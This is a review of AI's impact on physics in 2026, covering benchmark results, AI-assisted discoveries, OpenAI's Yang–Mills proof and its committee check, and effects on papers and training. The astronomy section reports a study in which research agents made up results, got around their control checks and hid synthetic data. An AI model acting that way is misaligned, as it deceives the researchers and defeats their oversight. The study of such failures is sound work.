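Current models are much better at calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but someone from a neighboring specialty would need much longer. Five AI agents (LLMs that can run programs and use other tools) worked on the problems without hints. All five models came out in August or September 2026.

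| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. This check would have missed any mistake that the expert and the model had both made. Some experts had also used AI to work out their answers, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Even so, the result is strong evidence that AI can save physicists time on calculations.

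Liu and colleagues found that even strong models sometimes reached the right result through steps that did not support it, though more capable models did so less often. Peiris wants authors to be able to defend the derivations in their papers, which they could not do if they copied one of these.

Every problem in *TheoPhysEval* had a definite answer that someone already knew how to find. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are worse at inventing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler problem when they get stuck. The researchers have no measurements of this, but their experience agrees with Schwartz's view that AI has not mastered choosing what to study.

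### New results obtained with AI

Schwartz tested this division of labor himself by supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, which sells Claude, describes the work. Schwartz wrote prompts and judged the results but never touched a file. Claude did the calculations, wrote the code and produced more than 110 drafts. The paper took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would otherwise have taken a year. Claude was sloppy, and he needed his expertise to catch its mistakes, so a beginner could not have supervised the work in the same way.

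In a second case, AI contributed more of the idea. *Surface Water Wave Scattering and the Hydrotope* (2026) studies how waves on deep water scatter off one another. The formula for this changes from one range of frequencies to another. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) describes how the physicists and an AI agent started with a simple expression for one range and, after a long exchange, arrived at a single formula for all of them. The AI also recognized the formula from the mathematics of splines, which are curves made by joining simpler pieces, and pointed out that it gives the volume of a box cut by a plane. The physicists had chosen the problem and had already spent some time on the subject. This case counts against the fear that LLMs can only repeat the consensus in a field, since the useful connection was to a different field.

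A team at Google automated more of the search. In *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) combined the model Gemini Deep Think with a program that explored many possible solutions and tested them numerically. In March they reported exact formulas for the gravitational waves that would come from cosmic strings, thin defects that may have formed in the early universe. An earlier attempt with AI had found only partial solutions. Brenner and colleagues call the result autonomous, but they chose the integral to solve, limited the search and designed the feedback.

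*Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* (Skuse, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and his colleague Francesco Zamponi used Claude to explain a mathematical relationship they had found a decade earlier in the physics of jamming. In another case, GPT-5.2 guessed a general formula for how certain gluons scatter, and a second model proved it. Anthropic (2026) noted that people had identified the problem and that the paper would have been interesting even without the formula.

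These cases show that AI can contribute to new physics, but not how often it does, because physicists rarely write papers about failed attempts to use it.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

The most ambitious result so far came in late October 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have long used them successfully with approximations and simulations, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, but nobody had defined the full theory from axioms and proved that it makes sense. The proof is the first step in one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It changes little in most physicists' everyday work.

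OpenAI sent the proof to the Nobel laureate David Gross before publishing it, and he formed a committee of five physicists to check it. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The computer cannot check whether the theorem matches what was announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were therefore comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones. They released the first proof a week later, after mathematicians complained about the secrecy, according to Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.

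In a statement on November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Demers had worried about this problem, but human authors also leave out credit, and one case is not enough to conclude that AI does so more often.

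### Data analysis in astronomy

Astronomers have less reason to be confident in agents that analyze data. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), published in November, reports that research agents repeatedly make up results in tests, get around the checks meant to control them, and fail to act on their own reviews. In one set of tests, letting agents report that they had failed reduced undisclosed synthetic data to 3.2% of runs. Synthetic data still appeared in more than half of the runs, but the agents usually disclosed it. The same option might have prevented some of the invented error bars in the Arizona class.

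*ASTRA* (2026) cites an earlier test by Ye and colleagues in which agents succeeded in fewer than a fifth of their attempts to replicate astrophysics papers. The gap between that result and GPT-6 Astra's 98% is partly due to the age of the models. It is probably also due to the task, since replicating a paper requires finding the right data and guessing at choices missing from the paper. It is unclear how much of the gap remains until someone repeats the test with the models of autumn 2026.

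### The number and quality of papers

There is little good data on how AI has affected the number of physics papers. Hell and colleagues write that daily submissions have risen drastically in recent years, but they give no figures and do not attribute the rise to AI. Saad and Ting estimate how many astronomy papers LLMs helped with, but not how many of those papers would have been written without them.

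Chandra and colleagues note that researchers sometimes write "incremental papers" by adapting a known calculation to a slightly different case, which is the kind of problem GPT-6 Astra solved for under $3. If universities continue to reward the number of papers, physicists will have both a reason and a cheap way to write more of them.

The fear that AI will produce papers faster than people can check them is well founded in mathematics and plausible but unmeasured in physics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog. About 45% came with some Lean code. Of the 400 or so without any, OpenAI had retracted three by mid-November because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it counts only the errors people found in the first few weeks. Gross's committee needed about a month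 to assess a single proof.

### Training and jobs

Chandra and colleagues write that, until recently, some of the problems in their test would have made good first projects for young researchers. Students would have learned the methods and gotten an original result. Now AI can produce the result for a few dollars, so they think professors should assign such problems only as practice. This supports the worry that AI is taking over tasks that physicists use to train students. Neither the Arizona class nor the benchmarks tested whether students who use AI end up understanding less physics.

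There is also no good evidence yet that AI has reduced the number of jobs or student places in physics, though Rao predicts that postdoc jobs will disappear. First-year graduate enrollment fell in fall 2025, but departments mostly blamed federal funding, and they made their offers before the strongest models existed.

Theoretical physics has been cheap to do, which has helped people at poorer institutions, but money could start to divide the field. Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to require much more computing, and the largest AI companies can already use far more of it than any physics department.

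### AI results that came after the survey

AIP's respondents took the survey in the summer of 2026, when AI was already very good at calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved 98.7% of Liu and colleagues' problems. The best-known results came later. On September 8, eight days after AIP published its survey, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents took less than 88 hours. The 722 papers and the Yang–Mills proof followed in October, and by early December Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was covering two proofs of VP versus VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of computation.

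If AIP repeated its survey now, more people might choose AI as one of the most important issues. The increase would probably be largest among theorists. Many of AIP's respondents are astronomers, medical physicists and teachers, whose work has less in common with proving theorems. Anyone who added AI would also have to drop one of their three choices, such as funding or public trust. Answers to the follow-up question might hardly change, since its middle option fits almost any view of the proofs.
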